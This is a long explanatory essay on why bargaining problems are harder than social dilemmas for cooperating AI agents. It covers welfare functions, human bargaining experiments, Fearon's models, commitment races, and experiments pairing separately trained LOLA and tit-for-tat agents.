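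Some disagreements remain whatever the units. Suppose two players divide 10 hours on a machine, Player 2 can use at most 6 of them, and neither gets anything without an agreement. The Nash function recommends 5 hours each, which maximizes the product of their shares. The Kalai-Smorodinsky function recommends 6.25 hours for Player 1 and 3.75 for Player 2, which gives each player 62.5% of their maximum (10 and 6 hours). Changing a player's units rescales that player's share by the same factor under both functions, so it cannot make the two recommendations match.

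Both players have a reasonable case. Player 2 can point out that everyone would have accepted an even split without the cap, and that the cap only rules out giving her more than 6 hours, which nobody was proposing. Nash's proof works the same way, starting from a symmetric problem with an obvious answer and then removing options that don't affect it. Player 1 can reply that an even split gives Player 2 five sixths of the time she could use but Player 1 only half. If Player 1 claims 6.25 hours and Player 2 claims 5, the claims add up to 11.25 and there is no deal. If each follows the other's principle instead, they claim 5 and 3.75, and 1.25 hours are left unused.

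The usual concert game doesn't show this kind of dispute because changing units can make it symmetric. This is possible in a game with two concerts only if the product of the payoffs is the same for both, and here 4 × 1 equals 2 × 2. If Bach instead gives (4, 1.4), the products are 5.6 and 4, so no change of units makes the game symmetric. The Nash function then selects Bach every time, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky function selects it in five rounds out of eight. The objection therefore applies to Stastny and colleagues' example, but not to their general claim.

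### Prediction or fairness

Nash was partly trying to predict what two highly rational and equally skilled bargainers would agree on, although he also wrote of "fair bargains". Kıbrıs distinguishes these two ways of reading a bargaining rule, as a description of negotiations and as advice to an arbitrator. A rule can describe negotiations well and still be bad advice to an arbitrator, or the reverse.

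Attitudes to risk are one source of disagreement. In the tariff negotiation with equal units, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky functions both give a tariff of 1/2. If the candidate becomes more averse to risk, so that a tariff of t is worth √t to it instead of t, the Nash tariff falls to 1/3 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky tariff to about 0.38. This makes sense as a prediction, because a party that fears a breakdown will settle for less, but it is harder to defend as a standard of fairness, since the candidate gets a worse deal for being cautious. Both functions also give each side a reason to pretend that it doesn't mind risk, so independence of units does not protect a welfare function against misreported preferences.

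Some models of how people bargain support the Nash function. In one, two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie, and each rejection multiplies the value of the pie by a factor δ. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer in the next round. If a proposer can expect a share s, they must therefore offer the responder δs, so s = 1 − δs, which gives s = 1/(1 + δ). Garrido-Merchán calculates that the first proposer gets two thirds of the pie when δ is 0.5, but only 50.25% when it is 0.99. Kıbrıs reports the general result that the outcome approaches the Nash solution as the players become more patient. He also describes a model by Eric van Damme in which the players announce bargaining rules instead of shares, and a procedure shrinks the set of possible agreements whenever their rules conflict. For a large class of rules, the only equilibrium is for both players to announce Nash's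 rule.

These results are a reason to choose the Nash function if the parties will bargain in that way. They help less when two companies deploy fixed policies without consulting each other, because the companies would first have to agree on the procedure.

### What people do in experiments

In their draft, Stastny and colleagues wrote that the experimental evidence was inconclusive about which welfare functions people prefer, citing a study from 1982. Later experiments have given clearer results, but these don't match any of the four functions.

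In *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, Navarro and Veszteg (2020) had 102 participants in Paris and 108 in Tokyo bargain over real money. Each pair had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens between two farms, and could chat and exchange offers freely. The farms differed in how many eggs a hen laid, how heavily eggs were taxed, and how many hens each side kept if there was no deal. Both players could see what each would earn from any division.

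The most common agreement gave both players the same amount of money. When one side's hens were more productive, participants adjusted the division to equalise earnings, so they did not treat units as irrelevant. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky functions, which ignore units, predicted the agreements poorly. People seem to make the comparison that the sceptic calls meaningless, at least when both sides earn money and each can see what the other gets.

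In five of the 12 situations, an equal split left one player with less than they would have had without a deal. A significant fraction of pairs still split equally when that player gave up at most 44% of what they would otherwise have kept, but few did when the sacrifice was 62% or more. On average, the "deal-me-out" rule came closest to the agreements. It picks the division nearest to equality that leaves neither side worse off than no deal.

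Equality also loses some of its appeal when it lowers the total. In *Efficiency Versus Equality in Bargaining*, Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2018) had 112 participants at a British university bargain in pairs in 22 situations. Each situation had two or three possible contracts, such as (50, 50) or (40, 240), and pairs had two minutes to agree on one. Almost every pair chose the equal contract when it also had the largest total. Fewer pairs chose it as its total fell, and in some situations more than half chose an unequal contract. Participants also tended to avoid an equal contract if another one was better for both.

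The same experiment casts doubt on the independence of irrelevant alternatives. On average, more pairs chose the equal contract when there were two unequal alternatives, each favouring a different player, than when there was only one, probably because the equal contract then looked like a compromise. Navarro and Veszteg had found support for the axiom, but Galeotti and colleagues point out that an axiom of this kind is easy to satisfy when one division is both equal and best in total. They cite a 1975 experiment in which Rudy Nydegger and Guillermo Owen asked pairs to divide a dollar, with one player's share capped at 60 cents. The pairs still split it evenly, which is the outcome under the Nash function but not under the Kalai-Smorodinsky function. The setup closely matches the machine-hours case, where the two functions give different answers, but the pairs did not disagree, perhaps only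 because 50 cents each was such an obvious answer.

People in the British experiment were willing to let chance decide which of them would be favoured, but rarely which principle to follow. When two unequal contracts mirrored each other, many pairs used the chat to play rock-paper-scissors, and they almost always honoured the result. When the choice was between an equal contract and a single unequal one, pairs almost never played.

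How much these habits vary between societies is less certain. Navarro and Veszteg found similar results in Paris and Tokyo, but most of their participants were university students in large, rich cities. Stastny and colleagues cite experiments that Joseph Henrich and colleagues published in 2001, which covered 15 small-scale societies, including foragers and herders. Behaviour varied much more between these groups than it had in earlier comparisons of students. Much of this evidence comes from games in which one player proposes a division and the other can only accept or refuse, so a generous offer may reflect fear of refusal as much as a sense of fairness. The evidence shows that people in different places expect different offers, but it doesn't show which welfare function they would endorse.

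Designers of artificial agents have already made different choices. According to the draft by Stastny and colleagues, several well-known methods for training agents to cooperate in social dilemmas implicitly maximise the total payoff. Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026) instead steer a negotiation model towards the Nash solution in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, on the grounds that models trained on human negotiations copy people's inefficient deals. By their measure, the model reached 99.45% of the ideal on artificial problems and 54.24% on human negotiations about camping supplies. Both choices are defensible, but in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky an agent that maximises the total payoff would go to Bach every time, while one that follows the Nash solution would go there only half the time.

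## Why is a bargaining problem harder than a social dilemma?

Agents that want to cooperate must choose an outcome and then keep to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, fair-minded players can easily choose mutual cooperation, but each then gains by defecting. In Bach or Stravinsky, the friends may never settle on a concert, but once both are at the Bach concert, Player 2 would only lose by leaving.

Bargaining problems are harder than social dilemmas in the narrow sense that an agreement is harder to reach in the first place. In other ways they are arguably easier. A single round of the prisoner's dilemma has no cooperative equilibrium, so cooperation needs repeated play, enough patience, and some way of seeing what the other player did. Bach or Stravinsky needs none of these. Even if each friend picks a concert by tossing a separate coin, they will meet half the time, and nobody has to police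 the result. But patience and the threat of retaliation, which help prevent cheating, don't help the players choose an agreement and can even get in the way.

Most real negotiations involve both tasks. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, the political scientist James Fearon argued that it is a mistake to ask which of the two games a negotiation resembles. Governments can write almost any treaty in many ways, so they first have to bargain over its terms and then stop each other from cheating. Only a few agreements, such as guidelines for air traffic control, largely enforce themselves.

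Case studies suggest that governments often find bargaining over a deal at least as difficult as enforcing it. Fearon cited Robert Putnam and Nicholas Bayne, who found little evidence that fear of cheating hampered the economic negotiations at the Bonn summit of 1978. But he pointed out that governments have little reason to negotiate seriously over a deal they expect to collapse. Researchers can therefore mostly study only negotiations in which enforcement already looked feasible, and these can't show whether bargaining or enforcement is harder in general.

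### Patience helps with enforcement but encourages holding out

Patience makes cooperation easier to sustain in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because a patient player cares more about future punishment. In a bargaining problem, patience also makes waiting for a better deal more worthwhile.

Suppose the friends play asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky repeatedly, and Player 1 chooses Bach every round. Player 2 can go along and get 1 per round, or hold out for Stravinsky and get 0 until Player 1 gives way, then 2 per round afterwards. If Player 1 gives way after n rounds, holding out is better when γⁿ is more than 1/2. At γ = 1/2, Player 2 only breaks even by waiting one round. This is the lowest γ at which the threat of permanent defection sustains cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. At γ = 0.96, Player 2 gains by waiting up to 16 rounds, and at γ = 0.99, up to 68. The same numbers apply to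 Player 1, who gets 4 per round from Bach and 2 from Stravinsky. While both hold out, both get 0.

Fearon's model combines this contest with the problem of cheating. Two states can sign deal x or deal y, where x is larger than y. A deal z gives State 1 a benefit of z per year and State 2 a benefit of 1 − z, so State 1 prefers x and State 2 prefers y. Each state waits for the other to concede, and during the wait State 1 loses c₁ per year and State 2 loses c₂. Once one concedes, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the deal determines the payoffs for mutual cooperation. The states discount the future at a rate r, and a low r means they are patient.

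In the second phase, a state that cheats gets a per year until the other notices, which takes a time Δ. After that, both defect forever and pay their yearly costs again. State 1 will keep to the deal if

rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c₁)/(a − z)],

and the condition for State 2 has c₂ in place of c₁ and 1 − z in place of z. Patience and quick detection both make the conditions easier to meet. An unequal deal is harder to enforce between equally powerful states, because the one with the smaller benefit has more to gain by cheating.

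Patience has the opposite effect in the first phase. In the equilibria where the states don't agree at once, the average delay is

(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

In Fearon's example, x = 1, y = 0, and each year of waiting costs each state 5. If the states discount the future by 10% a year, the average delay is one year, and they agree within the first year about 63% of the time. At 2%, the average delay is five years, and they agree within the first year only about 18% of the time. The delay is longer at the lower rate because the prize for winning, which is the yearly difference between the deals divided by the discount rate r, rises from 10 to 50, while the cost of a year of waiting stays the same.

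Patience reduces welfare less than the length of the delay suggests. In the least efficient equilibrium, each state expects exactly what it would have got by conceding at the start, whatever the value of r, because the losses from delay cancel the whole benefit of winning. Patient states wait longer, but each lost year is a smaller part of the future they care about.

The result also depends on the states having only two possible deals. If they can propose any compromise and know each other's payoffs, the standard models predict immediate agreement at any discount rate. Fearon's model also has more efficient equilibria, including some where one state concedes at once. He therefore claimed only that a long future will sometimes produce a damaging standoff in conditions where earlier theorists expected cooperation. Tingley later studied a similar negative relationship between repeated interaction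 and efficiency, and noted that most experimental work had stressed a positive one.

### Why it is risky to be flexible

When several outcomes are acceptable, a policy of accepting any of them works in pure coordination problems but not in bargaining problems. Stastny and colleagues used a small announcement game in their draft to show why.

Each player announces which outcomes they would accept. If the lists overlap, the procedure picks one of the shared outcomes at random, and both players carry it out. If the lists don't overlap, each player falls back on a default action, and the defaults in these examples don't match. The pure coordination game has the following payoffs.

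| Pure coordination | Player 2 accepts only A | Player 2 accepts only B | Player 2 accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 accepts only A** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Player 1 accepts only B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Player 1 accepts either** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

A player who accepts either option gets 1 whatever the other player announces. Accepting either is therefore never worse than being selective, and it can be better.

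In the draft's version of asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, the players announce welfare functions instead of concerts. One function is the total payoff, which leads to Bach, and the other penalises inequality, which leads to Stravinsky. For simplicity, the table below uses the concerts' names.

| Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | Player 2 accepts only Bach | Player 2 accepts only Stravinsky | Player 2 accepts either |
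|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 accepts only Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Player 1 accepts only Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Player 1 accepts either** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

If both players accept either concert, they get (3, 1.5) on average. But this isn't an equilibrium, because each player can do better by insisting on their preferred concert while the other still accepts either. Player 1 would get 4 instead of 3 by accepting only Bach, and Player 2 would get 2 instead of 1.5 by accepting only Stravinsky.

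The game has four equilibria in which neither player randomises. In two of them, Player 1 accepts only Bach and Player 2 accepts either Bach alone or both concerts, which gives (4, 1). In the other two, Player 2 accepts only Stravinsky and Player 1 accepts either Stravinsky alone or both, which gives (2, 2). These are the same two payoff profiles as in the original game, and the players still disagree about which is better.

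Announcing that they will accept either concert is always at least as good for Player 1 as accepting only Stravinsky, and for Player 2 as accepting only Bach. Removing these two dominated options leaves four cells.

| | Player 2 insists on Stravinsky | Player 2 accepts either |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 insists on Bach** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Player 1 accepts either** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

This is Chicken with unequal payoffs. Each player does best by insisting while the other is flexible, and both do worst if both insist. The players are still in dispute, now about who should be flexible instead of which concert to attend.

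The procedure still reduces the losses. In the equilibrium where both players randomise, each insists with probability 1/3, so they clash one time in nine and their average payoffs are 8/3 and 4/3. In the corresponding equilibrium of the original game, they fail to coordinate five times in nine, and their average payoffs are half as large.

Stastny and colleagues thought it might be reasonable to accept both standards anyway, because doing so works with more of the agents one might meet. They also expected the choice to become more complicated with more standards. The players could also dispute the draw, since Player 1 would prefer a lottery that picks Bach more often than Stravinsky. An agent that can follow several norms therefore needs some protection against agents that insist on one.

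A cooperative player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can protect itself against exploitation at little risk. Suppose it cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. At γ = 0.96, it gets a total of −51 against someone who always defects, compared with −50 for defecting from the start. Punishing a constant defector doesn't lower the player's payoff, because defecting is the best reply anyway. In Bach or Stravinsky, resistance does lower the payoff against a Player 1 who always chooses Bach. Player 2 gets a total of 25 by also choosing Bach and 0 by always choosing Stravinsky. Resistance is worthwhile only if it changes Player 1's behaviour, which it can't do if Player 1's policy is fixed.

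### Talking, tossing a coin and taking turns

People can often solve a pure coordination problem by talking. *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1989) tested whether this also works when their preferences conflict. People played a single round of symmetric Bach or Stravinsky. In one version, they couldn't communicate. In the others, either one player announced an intended action, both players did so once, or both did so in three successive rounds of announcements. The announcements weren't binding.

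Communication significantly increased how often the players reached an equilibrium. Cooper and colleagues found that one-way announcements worked best. Two-way communication left more conflict, although three rounds worked better than one. This may be because each player uses the message to claim their favourite concert. If the players only lacked information, two messages would probably help more than one. A single speaker settles the matter because nobody makes a rival claim, but, as Charness noted, the outcome then depends on which player gets to speak, so two companies would have to decide whose agent does.

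A coin toss that both players can see avoids giving either this advantage, at least in a symmetric game. It is also self-enforcing, because if Player 2 expects Player 1 to follow the coin to the Bach concert, Player 2 does best by going too. Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal (2018), in *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated–equilibrium recommendations*, tested a version in which a computer recommended an action to each player, with equal chances of favouring either. They used six games in which one player got a larger payoff than the other when they coordinated, with payoffs ranging from (10, 7) to (13, 1).

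In theory, a recommendation chosen by coin flip matters most when the payoffs are very unequal. In the (13, 1) game without recommendations, players in the equilibrium where both randomise coordinate only 13% of the time and earn 0.93 on average. If both followed the computer's recommendation, they would always coordinate and average 7. In practice, favoured players almost always followed the recommendation. The other players disobeyed more often when the payoffs were more unequal or when they lost less by disobeying. Some were evidently willing to give up a small payoff to prevent the other player from getting a much larger one.

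Anbarcı and colleagues explained this with a model in which a player's satisfaction falls by α for each unit by which the other player is ahead. Such a player follows an unfavourable recommendation only if α is at most the smaller payoff divided by the gap between the payoffs. This limit is 7/3 in the (10, 7) game but only 1/12 in the (13, 1) game, where even a slight dislike of being behind is enough to cause a failure. An agent trained only on its own reward has no such dislike, but adding an inequality penalty to the reward may create the same behaviour.

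A fair coin also settles the dispute only if the players accept it. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, the Nash welfare function selects the coin toss but the utilitarian and egalitarian functions do not, so players who agree to toss the coin are already choosing the Nash standard over the other two.

Taking turns has the same limitation, but it has worked fairly well among people who play a symmetric game repeatedly. In *Compromise or Alternation?* (2026), each pair had a choice of three matching outcomes. Two were unequal, each favouring a different player, and paid 250 and 50, 220 and 80, or 180 and 120, depending on the version. The third was a compromise that paid both players 100 in every version. Pairs who took turns on the unequal outcomes would average 150 each. Partners stayed together for 20 rounds and saw each other's choices after every round.

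Taking turns was the most common strategy in all three versions. But pairs coordinated least often when the payoffs were most unequal, and they were then more likely to choose the compromise, even though it gave both players less than taking turns. Pairs were more likely to take turns if both members had done so with earlier partners. This is encouraging for agents that keep learning after deployment, but less so for fixed policies, which get no practice rounds with a new partner.

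### Even a small conflict can disrupt coordination

People who cannot communicate sometimes coordinate by choosing an option that stands out, because each expects the other to notice it too. Economists call such an option a focal point and associate the idea with Schelling.

Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, studied how well focal points work when preferences differ. Participants chose between two Chicago skyscrapers, one of them the famous Sears Tower, while imagining that they were playing with a randomly matched University of Chicago student. When both players would get the same payoff for matching at either building, 90% of 60 participants chose the Sears Tower. At that rate, two randomly chosen participants would match 82% of the time.

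When the two players' payoffs differed by a minute amount, only 60% of 99 participants chose the Sears Tower. If the share was similar in both roles, a random pair would match about 52% of the time, hardly better than by tossing coins. Players still had far more to gain from matching than from getting their favourite, but a tiny conflict seems to have been enough to make them unsure what the other would do.

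The size of the conflict still matters, but its effect is not simple. Crawford and colleagues found that the pattern of failures changed with the payoff differences, which they attributed to the limited number of steps that people reason ahead about each other. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that raising the stakes made people more likely to coordinate on the option that stood out when the game was symmetric, but not when it was asymmetric.

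These were single-round games between people who could not talk, so the results probably overstate how often a small conflict would prevent agreement in an ordinary negotiation. The games more closely resemble two companies deploying fixed policies without consulting each other. An obvious convention may be enough to coordinate the policies if neither company cares which convention they use, but it is less reliable when each company prefers a different one.

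### Private information

So far we have assumed that the players know each other's payoffs. If they don't, communication gets no harder in a pure coordination problem, since nobody gains by lying about which options they like. But in a bargaining problem, both sides have a reason to understate how much they need a deal.

In the house sale, the buyer wants the seller to think he values the house at only a little over $16,000, and the seller wants him to think she would hardly part with it for $19,000. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining procedure can fully overcome this problem. Suppose a buyer and a seller each know only what an item is worth to themselves, and either might value it more. Then no procedure produces a sale exactly when the buyer values the item more, unless an outsider subsidises the deal or someone has to take part at an expected loss.

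The loss can be substantial even with a good procedure. Suppose the buyer's value and the seller's minimum are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between $16,000 and $20,000. Both write down a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is higher, the house sells at the midpoint. In the best-known equilibrium, the buyer understates his value and the seller overstates hers, so they trade only if the house is worth at least $1,000 more to him than to her. They miss about 44% of the worthwhile sales, but these are the sales with the least to gain, so the pair loses only about 16% of the total possible gain. No other procedure would do better on average.

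Delay can prove that a claim is true. In a second version of Fearon's model, each state knows its own yearly cost of waiting but knows only that the other's is between 1 and 2. A state with a high cost would also say that its cost is low, so a state has to prove a low cost by waiting. If one deal gives everything to State 1, the other gives everything to State 2, and the discount rate is 10%, a state with a cost of 2 concedes at once. A state with a cost of 1.5 waits about four years before conceding, and one with a cost of 1.1 waits about 17.

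The contest ends when one state gives way, after about three years on average. Fearon's formula gives about 11 years, but that is how long the more stubborn state would have been willing to wait. The correction doesn't affect his conclusion, because both figures double if the discount rate halves.

### Commitments that neither side sees in time

A player who can prove that they will never give way does not need to wait. Clifton (2020) traces the "commitment race" to this ability in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. The name comes from a 2019 post by Daniel Kokotajlo, and the standard example is a game of Chicken in which each driver wants to throw out the steering wheel before the other does.

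The danger is that both sides commit at once, as the buyer and seller did with their crossed letters. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on conflict between AI systems, describes a case in which two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. Because each needs time to verify what the other has done, both can lock in their demands before seeing that the demands are incompatible.

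How often bargaining fails depends on how much each side demands. Suppose each side either commits to demanding a share d, greater than half, or stays flexible. Two flexible sides split the resource evenly, a flexible side accepts whatever a committed one leaves, and two committed sides get nothing. In the equilibrium where both randomise, each side commits with probability 2d − 1. If d is 60%, each side commits 20% of the time, and both commit 4% of the time. If d is 90%, those figures rise to 80% and 64%, and the average share each side gets falls from 48% to 18%.

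Making the systems more transparent to each other reduces this risk, but it also makes committing first more rewarding. If each system can see the other preparing a commitment, they are less likely to make incompatible ones at the same moment. But as Clifton pointed out, a driver in a game of Chicken has less reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can't see it happen.

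## What happened when separately trained agents were paired?

In 2021, Stastny and colleagues tested whether fixed policies from separate training runs would clash. They trained agents on games of both classes, using two methods that had produced cooperation in social dilemmas. Their March draft covers the repeated prisoner's dilemma and repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky. Their workshop paper, *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, adds two grid games.

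### Learning that anticipates the other player's learning

An ordinary learner changes its policy in the direction that raises its own reward, as if the other player's policy were fixed. LOLA, introduced in "Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017), also takes into account that the other player is learning.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two players' policies, and let V₁ and V₂ be the players' expected rewards. Player 1 begins by predicting the other's next learning step. An ordinary Player 2 would change θ₂ by η × ∂V₂/∂θ₂, where η is the size of the step. Player 1 then works out its own expected reward after that step and adjusts θ₁ to raise it, allowing for the fact that changing θ₁ also changes the step Player 2 will take. For small steps, the resulting adjustment is proportional to

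∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η × ∂V₁/∂θ₂ × ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂.

The term before the plus sign is what an ordinary learner would use. The rest multiplies how much Player 1 gains from a change in θ₂ by how much a change in θ₁ alters Player 2's next step.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, LOLA makes it worthwhile to reward cooperation and punish defection, because the other player then learns to cooperate. Over 50 training runs, Foerster and colleagues found that pairs of ordinary learners averaged -1.98 per round, which is almost constant defection. Pairs of LOLA learners averaged -1.06, and 81% of the time they played tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the researchers were surprised that the agents had rediscovered this strategy.

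The same formula can push players apart in a bargaining problem. Suppose the friends play one round of asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, and let θ₁ and θ₂ be their probabilities of choosing Bach, both currently 1/2. The ordinary term is 1 for Player 1 and -0.5 for Player 2, so each is already moving towards their favourite concert. The extra term is 3η for Player 1 and -3η for Player 2. If η is 1, it makes the step towards the favourite four times as large for Player 1 and seven times as large for Player 2.

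Each player becomes more stubborn because stubbornness would work on an ordinary learner, but here the other player is also using LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes such agents as "arrogant" because each tries to shape the other's learning without accounting for the other doing the same. This calculation shows only the direction in which LOLA pushes each player's policy in a single round. In the repeated game, where policies can respond to earlier moves, most LOLA pairs that trained together learned to coordinate.

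### Tit-for-tat with a chosen welfare function

Cooperating takes a single move in the prisoner's dilemma but a long series of moves in most games, where an agent has to work out whether its partner is cooperating. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) proposed approximate Markov tit-for-tat for this purpose in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*. In a Markov game, the current state and the players' moves determine the probability of each next state.

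The designer first trains two policies, a selfish one and a cooperative one that maximises the players' total payoff. The agent starts with the cooperative policy. After each of its partner's moves, it estimates how much more the partner gained than it would have from the cooperative policy's move, and adds this to a running total. When the total passes a threshold, the agent switches to the selfish policy for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained by cheating. The agent then resets the total and returns to cooperation.

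Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the method in the Coin Game, a symmetric social dilemma in which players collect coins on a grid and can gain by taking each other's. Two tit-for-tat agents averaged 63 points each, compared with 68 for two unconditional cooperators and 2 for two selfish agents. A partner of the tit-for-tat agent scored 33 points more by always cooperating than by always defecting. A simpler agent, which defected forever after any unexpected move, averaged 2 points when paired with a copy of itself. Measuring the partner's gain avoids this problem, because a partner that cooperates by a slightly different route gains nothing from the difference.

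Lerer and Peysakhovich designed their method for games without a bargaining problem. They assumed that any two cooperative policies work together and that all of them divide the total payoff in the same way. Otherwise, they wrote, the agents would also have to settle how to cooperate and how to split the gains, a problem the paper left to future work. They noted that a designer could train the cooperative policy on something other than the total payoff.

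Stastny and colleagues did this with the total payoff and with an inequity-averse version of it. The inequity-averse version subtracts a penalty for the gap between the players' rewards and gives recent rewards more weight. They also made punishment harsher by replacing the selfish policy with one that minimises the other player's reward.

### Bach or Stravinsky against the prisoner's dilemma

In their draft, Stastny and colleagues ran each method 40 times in repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, where the payoffs are (4, 1) if both players choose Bach and (2, 2) if both choose Stravinsky. Each training run produced a policy for each player. The table gives the average payoffs per round when both policies came from the same run and when they came from different runs.

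| Agents | Same run | Different runs |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | 2.69, 1.34 | 1.30, 0.70 |
| Tit-for-tat, both utilitarian | 3.97, 1.01 | 3.87, 0.97 |
| Tit-for-tat, both inequity-averse | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.00, 2.00 |
| Tit-for-tat, one of each | n/a | 0.00, 0.00 |

For LOLA, these averages imply that the friends met in about 90% of rounds when their policies came from the same run, but only about 45% when they came from different runs. Trained agents from different runs therefore did about as badly as players in the one-round equilibrium where both randomise, which gives averages of (4/3, 2/3).

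LOLA policies that trained together mostly settled into one of three patterns: Bach every round, Stravinsky every round, or alternating between them. Stastny and colleagues attributed this to the policies' memory, which let each respond only to the previous round. The three patterns are also the best outcomes under the utilitarian, inequity-averse and Nash welfare functions respectively, although nobody had given LOLA a welfare function. Companies could therefore deploy agents that favor incompatible outcomes without having chosen a welfare function for them.

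In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, all the LOLA pairs cooperated, including pairs of agents from different runs. Separate runs reliably produced agents that had learned to reach mutual cooperation, and any two such agents are compatible.

The tit-for-tat agents also did almost as well with new partners as with their training partners if both agents used the same welfare function. When the functions differed, the agents never coordinated, regardless of which player had which function. This failure was to be expected of agents with different fixed choices, but it was less obvious that the ability to detect and punish cheating wouldn't help.

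This happens because neither agent detects anything to punish. Suppose Player 1 goes to the Bach concert and expects Player 2 to be there. Player 2 goes to Stravinsky and gets 0 instead of 1, so Player 1 records a gain of -1 for her. From her side, Player 1 gets 0 instead of 2, so she records a gain of -2 for him. The running totals fall every round and never reach the threshold for punishment. Punishing each other wouldn't have helped either, but the method has no other response to a partner who follows a different standard.

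The contrast between shared and different welfare functions is also sharper because Stastny and colleagues discarded some of the trained policies, as they reported in the workshop paper. These agents were trained on the total payoff but learned to go to Stravinsky, the outcome the other function favours. If they had been kept, some pairs with the same function would have failed to meet, and some pairs with different functions would have succeeded. Discarding them allows a cleaner test of conflicting welfare functions, but a company that trains an agent on a welfare function can't be sure that the agent will follow it.

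### Comparing scores across games

The two grid games are the Coin Game and an asymmetric version that Stastny and colleagues built for the study. In the asymmetric version, the players earn the largest total reward by always collecting certain coins together, but this benefits one player more than the other. A more equal arrangement lets the disadvantaged player sometimes take a coin alone. The game is also a social dilemma, so it tests both difficulties.

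Payoffs in a grid game and a concert game aren't directly comparable, and judging every game by one welfare function would favour the agents that happen to use it. Stastny and colleagues therefore calculated a normalised score. If w is a welfare function, π is the pair of policies being scored and d is an outcome that counts as failed cooperation, the score is the largest value of

[w(π) − w(d)] / [max w − w(d)]

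over all the welfare functions used in that game. Here max w is the highest value of w that any pair of policies could reach.

In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, going to Bach every round scores 1 because it has the highest possible total, 5. Going to Stravinsky every round has a total of 4, but it also scores 1 because it is the best outcome under the inequity-averse function. Never meeting scores 0. A low score therefore means that the players fell well short of what they could have achieved by either standard.

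The score also depends on what counts as failure. Stastny and colleagues list the payoffs for mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma as (-3, -3) in an appendix but (-2, -2) in their draft. If the game used the draft's payoffs and the score used the appendix's, two constant defectors would score 0.5 instead of 0. This would make the prisoner's dilemma look easier, but it would matter little here because the agents almost always cooperated.

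With both methods, agents from separate runs typically cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game. In the two asymmetric bargaining problems, scores fell slightly when the agents had the same welfare function and much more when they had different ones.

In the asymmetric Coin Game, pairs of tit-for-tat agents from separate runs scored 0.82 if both agents were utilitarian and more than 0.9 if both were inequity-averse. When one agent was utilitarian and the other inequity-averse, the score depended on which player had which welfare function. It was 0.12 with one assignment and about 0.9 with the other.

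The likely explanation is that an inequity-averse disadvantaged player sometimes takes a coin alone, and a utilitarian partner punishes this as cheating. Stastny and colleagues observed agents punishing actions that served the other agent's impartial standard. If the functions are swapped, the disadvantaged player is utilitarian and never takes the extra coin, though its inequity-averse partner would have tolerated it. Each agent then offers more than the other requires, and little is lost.

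The concert game has no such mild mismatch, but the division of machine hours does. Companies may well choose a standard that favours their own side, which would make the harmful combination the more common one.

The LOLA results in the asymmetric Coin Game provide little evidence about conflicting standards, because the agents in most runs learned something close to the egalitarian outcome. Stastny and colleagues labelled policies "utilitarian" if they were slightly closer to the highest total payoff, so pairs with different labels did little worse than pairs with the same one. The researchers also discarded runs in which neither agent learned to collect coins competently. The evidence from the grid that different standards cause failure therefore comes mainly from one combination of tit-for-tat agents.

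### A missing comparison

The experiments compare bargaining problems with social dilemmas, but not with pure coordination problems. This omission matters most for LOLA. In a pure coordination game with options A and B, nothing in LOLA favours either option, so separate training runs would presumably settle on each about half the time. About half of the pairs from different runs would fail to match, even though neither player prefers either option. Stastny and colleagues expected LOLA to fail even in symmetric Bach or Stravinsky.

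LOLA's failure is thus good evidence that separate training causes trouble in games with several efficient equilibria, but it doesn't show that the players' conflicting preferences made the trouble worse. Testing that would require giving the agents a remedy that works in pure coordination games, such as a convention or a chance to talk, and seeing whether it also works when each side prefers a different outcome.

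The tit-for-tat experiment has a better control. Agents from separate runs coordinated almost perfectly when they shared a welfare function, so separate training alone did not cause failure. Coordination failed when the experimenters gave one agent a different function. Because they chose the functions, the result doesn't show how often real developers would choose incompatible ones.

The LOLA results are not a comparable test of standards, because Stastny and colleagues sorted the LOLA policies by their outcomes after training. Two policies that both favour Bach will naturally do better together than one that favours Bach and one that favours Stravinsky.

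### How far the results carry over

Some of the assumptions made cooperation easier than it would be in practice. The agents knew each other's rewards, which both methods require. In the version of LOLA used for the concert game, each learner could also see the exact policy it was training against. Foerster and colleagues found that in the Coin Game, about 80% of the coins LOLA agents collected were their own colour when they could see each other's policies, but only about 60% were when they had to infer the policies from behaviour. Ordinary learners collected both colours indiscriminately.

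The separate runs also used the same code and method, so the high scores for agents with the same welfare function are probably optimistic. Stastny and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the best results when agents played with their training partners, as a company might if it had no access to its competitors' agents.

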